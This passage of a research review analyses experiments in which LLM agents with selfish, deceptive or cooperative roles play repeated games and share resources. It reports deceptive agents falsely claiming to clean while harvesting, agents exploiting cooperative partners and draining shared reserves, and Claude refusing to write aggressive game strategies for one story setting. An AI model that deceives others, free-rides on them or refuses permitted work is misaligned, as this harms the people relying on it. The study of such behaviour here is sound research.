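| Neutral among benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.17 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.45 |
| Neutral among deceptive | 0.90 | 3.45 | 0.85 | 2.51 |

When agents could exchange messages, a deceptive agent earned nearly five times as much among benevolent hosts as a neutral agent did. The deceptive role moved play toward self-interest here, and the neutral agent gave up too much.

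Exploitation fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the victim gains by retaliating. Switching to defection raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the exploiter's from 5 to 1. In the orchard, a victim that harvests instead of cleaning takes some of the deceiver's apples, but the crop eventually shrinks for everyone if fewer than two agents clean per round on average. The agents that clean can't stop one that doesn't from benefiting.

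With messages, each host of a deceptive agent cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds, so on average slightly more than the required two hosts cleaned per round. Without messages, each host cleaned in only 62% to 63% of rounds. If the hosts will keep the orchard clean whatever the deceiver does, a rational egoist in its place would harvest in every round, so the deceiver's free-riding in the game with messages does not exceed a rational egoist's.

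The deceptive agents claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds when they harvested. The hosts could have detected this, because their prompts listed what each agent had done in earlier rounds.

The deceiver's advantage seems to come from these messages. Without them, the deceptive newcomer earned 3.76 among benevolent hosts, slightly less than the neutral newcomer's 4.03. So an agent asked only to consider its long-run interest could free-ride about as profitably as one told to be self-interested, and the instruction to care more about its own payoff may have added little.

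Agents also gain less from exploiting others when more of them try it. A lone deceiver among three neutral agents earned 7.87 a round, while three deceivers with one neutral agent earned 3.45 each, probably because one agent could not clean enough for all of them.

### Fair and selfish GPT-4

An experiment without a neutral role can still reveal a loss if selfish and fair agents play the same kind of partner. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had GPT-4 play a five-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $300, $200, $100 and $0. Guo told the model to act like a human whose features were "payoff maximization, strategic thinking" and either "fairness concern" or "selfishness", and ran 100 games for each pairing.

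| Pairing | Cooperative choices | Rounds in which both cooperated | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair agents | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| One fair, one selfish | 18.9% | 2.2% | 64.4% |
| Two selfish agents | 9.1% | 2.6% | 84.4% |

These figures imply that a fair agent with a fair partner earned about $997 over the five rounds. A selfish agent with a fair partner can't have averaged more than $845, even if it was the one that defected in every round where only one player cooperated. With a fair partner, the selfish role therefore cost an agent at least $150 a game. Two selfish agents earned about $545 each.

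The fair agents played much like tit-for-tat. They almost always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but cooperated only 2% of the time after a partner exploited them. Against a tit-for-tat partner, constant defection earns $700, while cooperating until the last round earns $1,100.

A selfish agent could also have restored cooperation after defecting. When a partner cooperated despite a fair agent's defection, the fair agent returned to cooperation 75% of the time. An agent that exploited its partner in the first round could give up $100 by cooperating in the second and, if its partner then returned to cooperation, finish $300 better off than if it had kept defecting. But selfish agents cooperated only 10% of the time in the round after exploiting a partner.

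Guo's benchmark is the repeated game's subgame perfect equilibrium, which is to defect in all five rounds. Two selfish agents came fairly close to it. But the agents didn't know their partner's role, so cooperating could still have the higher expected payoff, as in the earlier examples. Compared with constant defection, playing tit-for-tat until the last round and then defecting gains $400 if the partner reciprocates and loses $100 if the partner always defects, so it earns more on average whenever more than one partner in five reciprocates. Selfish agents can play close to the equilibrium with each other and still do badly with fair partners.

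The fair agents also departed from self-interest by usually cooperating in the final round. Their written reasoning shows that this was partly a mistake, because some of them reasoned as if defecting could provoke the other player to defect in the same round.

### FAIRGAME's selfish and cooperative labels

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a one-word role, "selfish" or "cooperative". They tested a GPT-4 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and were told the number of rounds in only some games. The prompt also told agents with either role to minimize their penalties.

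The experiment used three sets of penalties. The thresholds below are the grim-trigger values that these penalties imply.

| Version | Lone defector | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone cooperator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Conventional | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.63 |

Averaged over both labels, the models cooperated most in the mild version and least in the harsh one. This is the order we would expect from the thresholds, so the models responded to incentives in roughly the right direction.

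Selfish pairs received high penalties with little variation, and selfish agents exploited cooperative ones in mixed pairs. Buscemi and colleagues explain the selfish pairs' result by saying that "mutual defection is the rational choice", and they call defection the dominant strategy. Defection is dominant in a single round, where it does best whatever the partner does, but constant defection is not dominant over ten rounds. Against a tit-for-tat partner in the conventional version, it leads to a total penalty of 54, compared with 18 for cooperating until the last round.

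Backward induction supports constant defection only in the games with an announced length. In the conventional version of the other games, two egoists could sustain cooperation if they believed the chance of another round was above one third. The prompt gave no probability, and mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't single out either outcome. Two agents that always defected would each receive a total penalty of 60, compared with 20 each if they always cooperated.

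The reports also disagree about what happened when agents knew how many rounds the game would last. Backward induction predicts more defection and higher penalties when the length is known. *FAIRGAME* links lower penalties to an unknown length in one passage, at least in English, but then says penalties were higher in all settings when the length was unknown. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the conventional version, reports generally lower penalties when the length was unknown. We can't tell from these accounts whether the models reasoned back from the final round. Buscemi and colleagues found that announcing the length made no difference to selfish pairs, as one would expect if they were defecting anyway.

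The follow-up also shows that the labels had no consistent effect across models. Selfish Mistral agents received lower penalties when paired together than cooperative Mistral agents did, while Llama showed nearly the opposite pattern. Language mattered as well. Pairs of cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in the other four languages. (The methods section lists Gemini where the results report Claude.)

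Proverbio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions for a single-round dilemma can change when the game is repeated, yet they describe the models' general tendency to defect as matching the single-round Nash equilibrium. Neither paper tested a neutral label, so we also can't tell from the gap between selfish and cooperative pairs which label moved the models away from their usual play.

Buscemi and colleagues found stronger signs of role-playing when they replaced the labels with famous names. An agent playing Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, and one playing Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. A payoff-maximizing agent would have stopped cooperating with a partner that always defected, so the Gandhi agent must have been playing its character rather than trying to minimize its penalties.

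The selfish label also lowered payoffs in a game that offers no reward for exploiting a cooperator. In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different options, but they earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If they match, the player whose favorite was chosen earns 10 and the other earns 7. Buscemi and colleagues found that selfish agents coordinated much less and earned low payoffs. A rational egoist that expects its partner to insist on the partner's favorite will choose that option too, because 7 is better than nothing. Over repeated rounds, two egoists could take turns getting their favorite and average 8.5 each.

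Rational players can sometimes fail to match. A single round has an equilibrium in which each player chooses its favorite option 59% of the time, and they match in just under half of cases. Each then earns 4.1 on average, which is also the most that either can guarantee itself. Two agents that always choose their favorites earn nothing, although either could gain by switching to the other's favorite.

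## Selfish strategies written out before play

When a model picks its moves one at a time, researchers see only how it responds to situations that arise. If both players defect from the start, researchers don't learn what the selfish agent would have done with a partner that kept cooperating. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoided this problem by having models write a complete strategy before the game.

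The experimenter describes the game and asks the model to write a strategy in words that suits a given attitude, such as "aggressive". A second request turns the description into a Python function that takes the history of the game and returns either cooperate or defect. The function then plays the whole game without consulting the model again. Anyone can read the function, run it against a chosen partner, or give it histories that would never occur in play. Models that choose move by move sometimes fail to notice simple patterns, such as an opponent copying them, and this method removes that source of error.

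### Aggressive strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

The 2025 study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches of 1,000 rounds. For each prompt format, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The "aggressive" role is closer to a rival's than to a rational egoist's, although the word could mean seeking either a high score or a lead over the opponent.

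The default prompt described the game in the language of game theory. In the "refine" format, the model also criticized and rewrote its strategy. In the "prose" format, it first wrote a plan for a story with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and then adapted the plan to the game. Claude often refused to write aggressive strategies for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

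The table shows average points per round. "Aggressive with cooperative" is the score of an aggressive strategy whose partner is cooperative, and the last column is that partner's score.

| Model and format | Cooperative with cooperative | Aggressive with cooperative | Aggressive with aggressive | Cooperative with aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o, refine | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
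| GPT-4o, prose | 2.82 | 2.29 | 1.65 | 2.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 2.86 | 2.18 | 1.87 | 2.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 2.64 | 2.24 | 1.64 | 2.02 |

With a cooperative partner, an aggressive strategy earned between 0.40 and 1.57 points a round less than a cooperative one. Most of the cooperative strategies opened with cooperation and then played something like tit-for-tat, so they punished aggression. Measured by payoff forgone, the aggressive strategies over-defected. They did better at outscoring their partners, at least for GPT-4o, whose default aggressive strategies beat cooperative partners by 2.09 to 1.55. Claude's gave up far more points than GPT-4o's and finished only 0.01 ahead of their partners.

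Aggression was the better choice only under the default prompt with an aggressive partner. For GPT-4o, it gained 0.26 points a round in that case and lost 0.91 with a cooperative partner. If every partner were either aggressive or cooperative, an egoist should choose an aggressive strategy over a cooperative one only when more than 78% of partners are aggressive. For Claude, the threshold is 91%.

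Self-criticism raised the scores of aggressive strategies, and Willis and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's improvement to greater cooperation. So some of the original loss came from poor planning, which the model could partly correct without changing its attitude.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the default prompt, all four models' aggressive strategies earned less than their cooperative ones with every type of partner, including aggressive partners. GPT-5.4 Mini's results were the most extreme. Its aggressive strategies cooperated in 2.5% of rounds with cooperative partners and earned 1.08 points a round, while cooperative strategies earned 3.00 with each other. Over 1,000 rounds, the aggressive player finished about 5 points ahead of its partner but earned about 1,900 fewer than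 a cooperative player would have. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies were milder, cooperating 63% of the time with cooperative partners and earning 2.40 points a round.

A plain instruction to maximize payoff led to more reciprocal play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were told only to maximize their final score, while others were also told to cooperate where possible or to deceive where useful. Over ten revisions, the programs became simpler and moved toward variants of tit-for-tat. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

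### Which attitudes take over

The 2025 study also tested which attitudes would spread if successful players were copied more often. Each of twelve players has an attitude and, for every match, draws a random strategy written for that attitude. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation picks one player, with a probability proportional to its total score, and replaces a random player with a copy of it. This procedure, which biologists call a Moran process, repeats until only one attitude is left.

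If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its initial share of the population. Starting from four players of each kind, aggressive players took over in 4% to 19% of runs, well below the one third expected by chance. Starting from eight aggressive players out of twelve, they took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. The 66% was for GPT-4o's default strategies, which did well against each other.

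When the researchers reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive strategies no longer had an advantage, even with aggressive partners. Yet aggression generally took over more often, because the reversals also disrupted cooperation between the other strategies and narrowed the gap in scores. A disposition that lowers an agent's score can therefore survive for a long time if the loss is small.

### Selfish strategies in groups

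Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended the method to larger groups and used an attitude closer to egoism. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude in each game, split equally among four words for that attitude. The selfish words were "selfish", "self-interested", "individualistic" and "opportunistic". The strategies for each selfish word were more like those for the other three than like the collective strategies, so the results don't depend on one loaded word.

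All the games last 20 rounds, and the players know this. They see how many others cooperated in each past round, but not who, and they can't communicate. These are the three games:

- **Public goods.** This is the game described earlier, with a multiplier of 2.
- **Collective risk.** Each player keeps one point or gives it up to help prevent a disaster. If at least half the group gives, everyone receives 2 points.
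- **Common pool.** Each player takes either a small or a large share of a stock that partly regrows.

In the collective-risk game, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, defecting isn't always best, even in a single round. A player who gives always loses 1 point, but gets 2 back if the group would otherwise be exactly one giver short. An egoist should therefore give if the chance of being the decisive player is above one half. If exactly half the group gives, nobody can gain by switching, even in the last round. But it is hard to work out who should give. When the others each give independently with the same probability, the chance of being decisive never exceeds 44% in a group of four, or about 10% in a group of 64.

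### The common-pool game with four players

With four players, the stock starts at its maximum of 16. A player who shows restraint takes one eighth of the stock, and a defector takes one quarter. The remaining stock, R, then grows to R + 2R(1 − R/16), capped at 16.

If all four show restraint, each takes 2, the remaining 8 units grow back to 16, and the next round is the same. If they do this for 19 rounds and all defect in a final round, each player gets 19 × 2 + 4 = 42. If all four defect in the first round, each takes 4 and nothing is left to grow back.

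Despite that difference, universal defection is an equilibrium. Suppose one player shows restraint in the first round while the other three defect. That player takes 2 units and leaves 2 in the pool, which grow to 5.5. If all four defect in the second round, the player gets another 1.375, for a total of 3.375. Continued restraint would earn even less, so the player does better by defecting at once and taking 4.

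The same equations rule out any other subgame perfect equilibrium. In the last round, everyone defects and takes a quarter of the remaining stock. In the round before, if the stock is S, a player who shows restraint takes S/8 less and leaves that amount in the pool. It can at most triple to 3S/8, and the player will get only a quarter of that, or 3S/32. This is less than the S/8 it gave up, so each player defects whatever the others do. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. It also works for any group larger than four, where each player gets back an even smaller share of what it leaves.

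An egoist whose partners don't reason this way may have good reason to show restraint. The next table shows one player's totals over 20 rounds when the player's partners always show restraint.

| Group size | Restraint until the last round | Defecting every round | Each partner's total when the player always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 46 | 23 |
| 64 | 42 | 79 | 39 |

In a group of four, the constant defector gains only 4 points because it depletes the stock it draws from. It would do slightly better, with about 47 points, if it held back for eight rounds and then defected for twelve. In a group of 64, one defector barely affects the stock and can take nearly twice as much as the others throughout.

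### How often the selfish strategies cooperated

Willis and colleagues measured cooperation by giving each function every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. There are 5,461 such histories, including the empty one before the first round. The table shows the average cooperation rate over all of them.

| Model and attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
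| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |

These rates make the selfish strategies look more hostile than they are. The number of possible histories quadruples each round, so three quarters of them lead into the last round, where the selfish strategies almost always defect. Defecting in the last round is the right choice for an egoist in the public goods and common-pool games. If a set of public goods strategies never cooperated in the last round, an overall cooperation rate of 8% would mean a rate of 32% in the earlier histories, and 14% would mean 56%.

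The average cooperation rate also does not show when the strategies cooperate. Claude's selfish strategies have the highest rate in the common-pool game, but they start aggressively and tend to show restraint later, when the stock is low. Gemini's selfish strategies are more likely to cooperate in the first round, which matters most because the game can end immediately if every player defects.

### What happened as selfish strategies became more common

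The researchers then ran the functions in groups of 4 to 256 players with different mixtures of selfish and collective strategies. They measured welfare efficiency, which is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% at the highest.

In the public goods game, groups of Gemini's strategies did well even when every member was selfish. Welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, and GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the worst possible result. In the collective-risk game, welfare peaked when about half the strategies were collective, because any givers beyond half the group lose their points without benefit. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies reached only 50% efficiency.

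The researchers simulated 512 users, who each choose a model and an attitude, to see which strategies would spread. Users play in random groups, then each compares scores with one other user and may copy that user's choice. The chance of copying rises from 27% when the other user's score is lower by the largest possible margin to 73% when it is higher by that margin. Users also occasionally change their choice at random, which keeps every option available. The table averages the last 100 of 2,000 generations over 100 runs, except for the bottom row, which follows from the payoffs.

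| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish share, groups of 4 | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Selfish share, groups of 64 | 89% | 91% | 81% |
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Efficiency if all 64 always defect | 0% | 24% | 0% |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than a group would score if everyone defected. A group in which nobody gives still scores above zero, because the game's worst outcome is to fall one giver short.

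### Collective loss or over-defection?

Groups form at random from a large population, so selfish and collective strategies face nearly the same mixture of partners. A type usually spreads because it earns more with those partners. In groups of 64, the selfish strategies therefore seem to have earned their users more than the collective ones would have, even though everyone ended up worse off.

In the public goods game, a player in a group of 64 gets back 1/32 of each point it contributes, a net loss of 31/32. It also gets 1/32 from each point someone else contributes. Contributing a point therefore benefits the player only if it leads to more than 31 extra contributions by others over the rest of the game. In a group of four, it only has to lead to more than one. A single player among 64 could have such a large effect only if its contribution raised the number of contributors past a threshold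 at which many others decide to cooperate. An egoist also has reason to defect because the players know when the game will end. Low cooperation in these large groups is a serious collective loss, but it isn't clear evidence that the agents defect more than a rational egoist would.

Games in groups of four provide better evidence that selfish agents defect more than a rational egoist would. In the common-pool game, Claude's selfish strategies fell to 1% of the population and GPT's to 2%, while Gemini's selfish strategies held 41% and its collective ones 43%. All of them had similar partners, so Claude's and GPT's selfish strategies probably lost points by taking too much too early. When the researchers made users more responsive to differences in scores, Gemini's selfish strategies rose to 87% of the population and welfare efficiency was 94%. Strategies written to be selfish can therefore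 preserve a shared resource, although the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to exhaust it in the first round.

Selection by imitation doesn't always favor the strategies that earn the most in absolute terms. In a single game of the collective-risk dilemma studied in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, players who contribute less earn more than their groupmates, even if this makes the group fail. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favored the model that contributed least. When a population of 30 formed random groups of six, imitation favored a model that contributed exactly its fair share, if the risk of disaster was moderate or high. A player can earn more than its groupmates while reducing its own earnings, so out-earning them doesn't show that it is a good egoist.

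### Looking for excess in the code

For each model, Willis and colleagues published the selfish public goods function closest to that model's average. All three functions defect in the first and last rounds. GPT's function contributes only after at least half the other players have contributed in two consecutive rounds, with no decline. If fewer than half contribute in two consecutive rounds, it defects for the rest of the game.

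Whether this is excessive depends on what the other players require. Suppose a group of four contains three reciprocators that contribute in the first round. In later rounds, lenient ones contribute if at least two of the other three players did so in the previous round, and strict ones contribute only if all three did. Lenient partners can sustain each other's contributions without the fourth player, but strict partners can't. These are the fourth player's totals over 20 rounds:

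| Fourth player's strategy | With lenient partners | With strict partners |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 21.5 |
| Contribute until the last round, then defect | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT's typical selfish function | 41.5 | 21.5 |

With strict partners, the function defects too much: its opening defection ends cooperation for good and loses it 19 points. With lenient partners, it defects too little. They keep contributing after it defects, which suggests that they would contribute whether or not it did, yet it starts contributing in the third round and gives up 8.5 points. The function seems to use cooperation to reward partners for past good behavior, whereas an egoist would consider whether contributing changes what they do next.

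An egoist that didn't know which kind of partners it had would also have to guess. Choosing between the first two strategies in the table, it should contribute if the chance that its partners are strict is above one in three. Whether an opening defection is an error therefore depends on which partners the strategy should expect, so an inspector has to state which partners those are.

The 2026 study has 9,216 functions, too many to check by hand, but a program could run each one against a set of reciprocators and calculate the payoff it forgoes. Language models could help by reading the code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and strategy names from 239 programs for the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator. That test would miss the problem with strict partners,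 because a constant cooperator never responds to a defection.

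## Shared resources with a calculated self-interested optimum

In the 20-round common-pool game that Willis and colleagues designed, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to exhaust the stock immediately. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a game in which, by their calculation, selfish users preserve the stock if they give later rounds enough weight. They then had language models play it and compared the results with that calculation. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether self-interested agents overuse a shared resource.

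### The energy reserve

Four copies of one model each manage a household that produces electricity by day and uses it at night. Each household has 7.25 kWh of surplus per day and needs 10 kWh per night, of which 3 kWh is flexible. By day, it can store its surplus in its own battery or give some to a shared reserve. At night, it can switch off flexible demand (curtailment). Its battery then covers what it can, and the household may request the rest from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, every household receives the same fraction of its request, and the utility grid supplies the shortfall at a high price.

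Each agent's prompt includes the instruction to "maintain your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts" and a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you". It doesn't include a request to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents can't send messages. They see the reserve's current state but not its earlier levels or what the others have withdrawn. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this.

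In this game, an agent can't request more energy from the reserve than it still needs that night. It therefore can't stockpile energy, and overuse means failing to cut back.

Under the logistic rule, a reserve that holds S and has capacity K regrows each day by

rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the regrowth rate. At its peak, with the reserve half full, regrowth equals rK/4. With a capacity of 60 kWh and r = 0.611, the peak is 9.17 kWh a day. A household that uses all its own surplus still needs 2.75 kWh a night, so the four together need 11 kWh. The demand-to-yield ratio compares the two figures:

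ρ = (total demand on the reserve) / (rK/4) = 11 / 9.17 = 1.2.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 kWh and varied the regrowth rate to produce ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The reserve always starts half full, at 30 kWh. At a ratio of 1.2, the households must together save 1.83 kWh a round, or 0.46 kWh each, to hold the reserve steady. Each can cut up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, so they can easily avoid depletion.

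The reserve gap measures how far the reserve falls below the half-full level at which it regrows fastest. For each round, it is

max(0, K/2 − S) / (K/2),

with S measured at the end of the night, and the gap for a run is the average over all 24 rounds. A run in which the reserve never ends a night below half of its capacity has a gap of 0. If the reserve stays above that level for twelve rounds and is then empty for twelve, the gap is 0.5. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear down the capacity K, and the gap uses the reduced value.

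### The planner and open access

To calculate what the households should do, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to each kWh bought from the utility and 0.5 to each kWh of curtailment, and they discount losses in later rounds. The reserve has no value of its own in this calculation, so saving energy in it is worthwhile only if that reduces later losses.

A rule sets three fixed fractions: the share of surplus to contribute, the share of flexible demand to curtail, and the share of the remaining need to request. In the planner benchmark, a single decision-maker chooses one rule for all four households to minimize their combined cost. In the open-access benchmark, each household chooses its own rule to minimize only its own cost, taking the others' rules as given.

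The open-access calculation starts with a small set of rules and finds a stable mixture of them. A search program then looks for a rule that would serve one household better against that mixture, adds it to the set, and repeats. It stops when it can find no rule that would improve a household's result by more than about 5%.

With a discount factor of 0.95, households preserve the reserve in both benchmarks at every ratio. With a factor of 0.90, the planner still preserves it in the four main conditions, but under open access the reserve gap is 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2. In these calculations, selfish households drain the reserve only if they also give later rounds too little weight.

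### What the models did

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3, with ten runs per model in each condition. The table shows the average reserve gaps. The "no restraint" column shows the result of the published equations for four households that always store their whole surplus, never curtail, and request everything they still need. In the last row, the reserve regrows faster but demand is higher.

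| Demand-to-yield ratio | No restraint | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 | Open access, factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1.2, fast regrowth | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

All three models preserved the reserve when demand was at or below peak regrowth, but households with no restraint would have done the same. This result shows only that the prompt doesn't cause depletion when energy is plentiful, not that the models were conserving energy.

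At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve ran almost completely dry in 29 of the 30 runs. The households bought between 93% and 99% of their utility energy in the second half of the run, so the agents met their needs early on while buying little from the utility.

Grok's groups behaved almost exactly as they would have under the no-restraint rule. In the first twelve rounds at a ratio of 1.2, they requested an average of 1.11 times the peak regrowth, the same as under that rule. They cut back once the shortage arrived. The four households would otherwise have bought about 112 kWh from the utility, but they bought only 28, so they must have switched off most of the rest. GPT and Gemini conserved more than Grok, but not enough to save the reserve.

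Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the models as behaving like "impatient optimisers" because the gaps resemble those under open access with a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.92. They add that this doesn't measure any discount factor inside the models. The no-restraint column shows that, at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, open access with a factor of 0.90 already produces the same gap as no restraint. A lower factor could hardly widen the gap, so Grok's match with 0.90 is equally consistent with giving the future no weight.

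### Faster regrowth and more reasoning

The fast-regrowth condition helps separate these possibilities. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the regrowth rate to 0.90 and total demand to 16.2 kWh, which keeps the ratio at 1.2. Selfish households with a discount factor of 0.90 conserve more in this condition than in the slower one, and their gap falls from 0.58 to 0.19. The models' gaps rose to between 0.63 and 0.72. All three models therefore used the reserve much more heavily than even the benchmark households with the lowest discount factor tested.

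When the slower 1.2 condition was repeated with the models set to reason longer, Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10, so most of its overuse disappeared with no change in its goal. GPT's gap went from 0.39 to 0.46 and Grok's stayed at 0.58, and neither difference was statistically significant. The average reserve still fell below half of its capacity for all three models.

### Did the agents hurt themselves?

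The agents clearly hurt their groups, but they may not have acted against their own interests, because a household that saves energy shares the benefit with three others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report the agents' individual costs, but their equations allow an estimate.

The next table gives one household's total cost over 24 rounds at a ratio of 1.2, without discounting. A household that holds back curtails 0.46 kWh in every round after the first. Households need very little from the reserve in the first round because the battery starts partly charged. A household that doesn't hold back takes all it needs until the reserve runs out and then curtails, which is cheaper than buying from the utility.

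| | Three partners hold back | Three partners don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Household holds back** | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| **Household doesn't hold back** | 0 | 14.0 |

If all four households hold back, each has a cost of 5.3 instead of 14.0. A household that holds back alone saves only 0.3, because its restraint delays the collapse by about three rounds but adds to its cost the whole time. If its partners hold back, it does better by free-riding, since the reserve lasts beyond round 24 anyway. Over the length of the actual runs, the game is therefore close to a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the loss comes from the agents' failure to conserve together.

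The agents didn't know that the run would end after 24 rounds, and in a longer game free-riding eventually hurts the free-rider. How much this matters depends on how many rounds an agent expects. If the discount factor is the chance of another round, 0.95 corresponds to 20 rounds on average and 0.90 to 10, but the prompt doesn't include this probability. An agent that expected about ten rounds could drain the reserve and still match the open-access benchmark. But the agents were also told to maintain their supply for the whole run, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring later rounds altogether, as Grok seems to have done.

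The benchmark's fixed rules also overstate the cost of depletion. Once the reserve is empty, a household that never curtails must buy all its missing energy from the utility, while a real agent can start curtailing and halve that cost. Suppose one household free-rides on three restrained partners in an endless game with a discount factor of 0.95. It saves roughly 4 units of discounted cost before the reserve runs out. Under a fixed rule it later loses about twice that, but if it can switch to curtailment it roughly breaks even. A selfish household that can adapt might therefore need more patience than the benchmark implies before it has a clear reason to conserve.

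Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium is approximate and covers only fixed rules. A full solution would let each household's choice depend on the state of the reserve.

The agents also had less information than the benchmark households. To anticipate the problem, an agent had to guess that the other three needed as much as it did and notice that four times 2.75 exceeds the expected inflow of 9.17. It could not see the reserve fall between rounds, or identify or punish a heavy user. Two of the three models are also the small versions of their families. Short-sightedness is therefore only one of several explanations for the agents' behavior.

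The study is therefore good evidence that self-interested agents can ruin a resource they all depend on, and that one model did almost nothing to prepare for a shortage it could have predicted. It is weaker evidence that individual agents defected more than a rational egoist would, because the calculation that restraint is optimal depends on a discount factor the agents never received and on rules simpler than the ones they could follow.

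### GovSim

An earlier test gave agents much more information. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses for good. The other two versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river, use nearly the same mathematics.

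GovSim's standard agents are close to rational egoists by design, because the prompt gives each one the goal of earning as much as it can over the long term.

Piatti and colleagues didn't calculate an egoist's best play, but it is easy to work out in simple cases. Five agents can each catch 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock, or 120 tons each over a year. If four partners always catch 10, an agent that takes everything else in the first month gets 60 tons and ends the game, so it does better by holding back if it expects more than six months of fishing. But emptying the lake can be the best response to partners who are emptying it too. If the four partners each take 20 tons in the first month, an agent that takes only 10 leaves just 10 to double and ends up with about 14 tons, compared with 20 if it had also taken 20.

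Most of the 15 models destroyed the resource in the first month or soon after, and their agents each earned about 20 of a possible 120 units. Across the three versions, GPT-4o preserved the resource in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Some of the successful groups made the opposite mistake and caught too little. GPT-4o's agents preserved the lake in every fishing run but caught only 71 tons each. Since the lake can't hold more than 100 tons, leaving more than 50 doesn't increase the next month's stock. The agents gave up about two fifths of their possible catch without benefiting anyone, which an egoist would not do.

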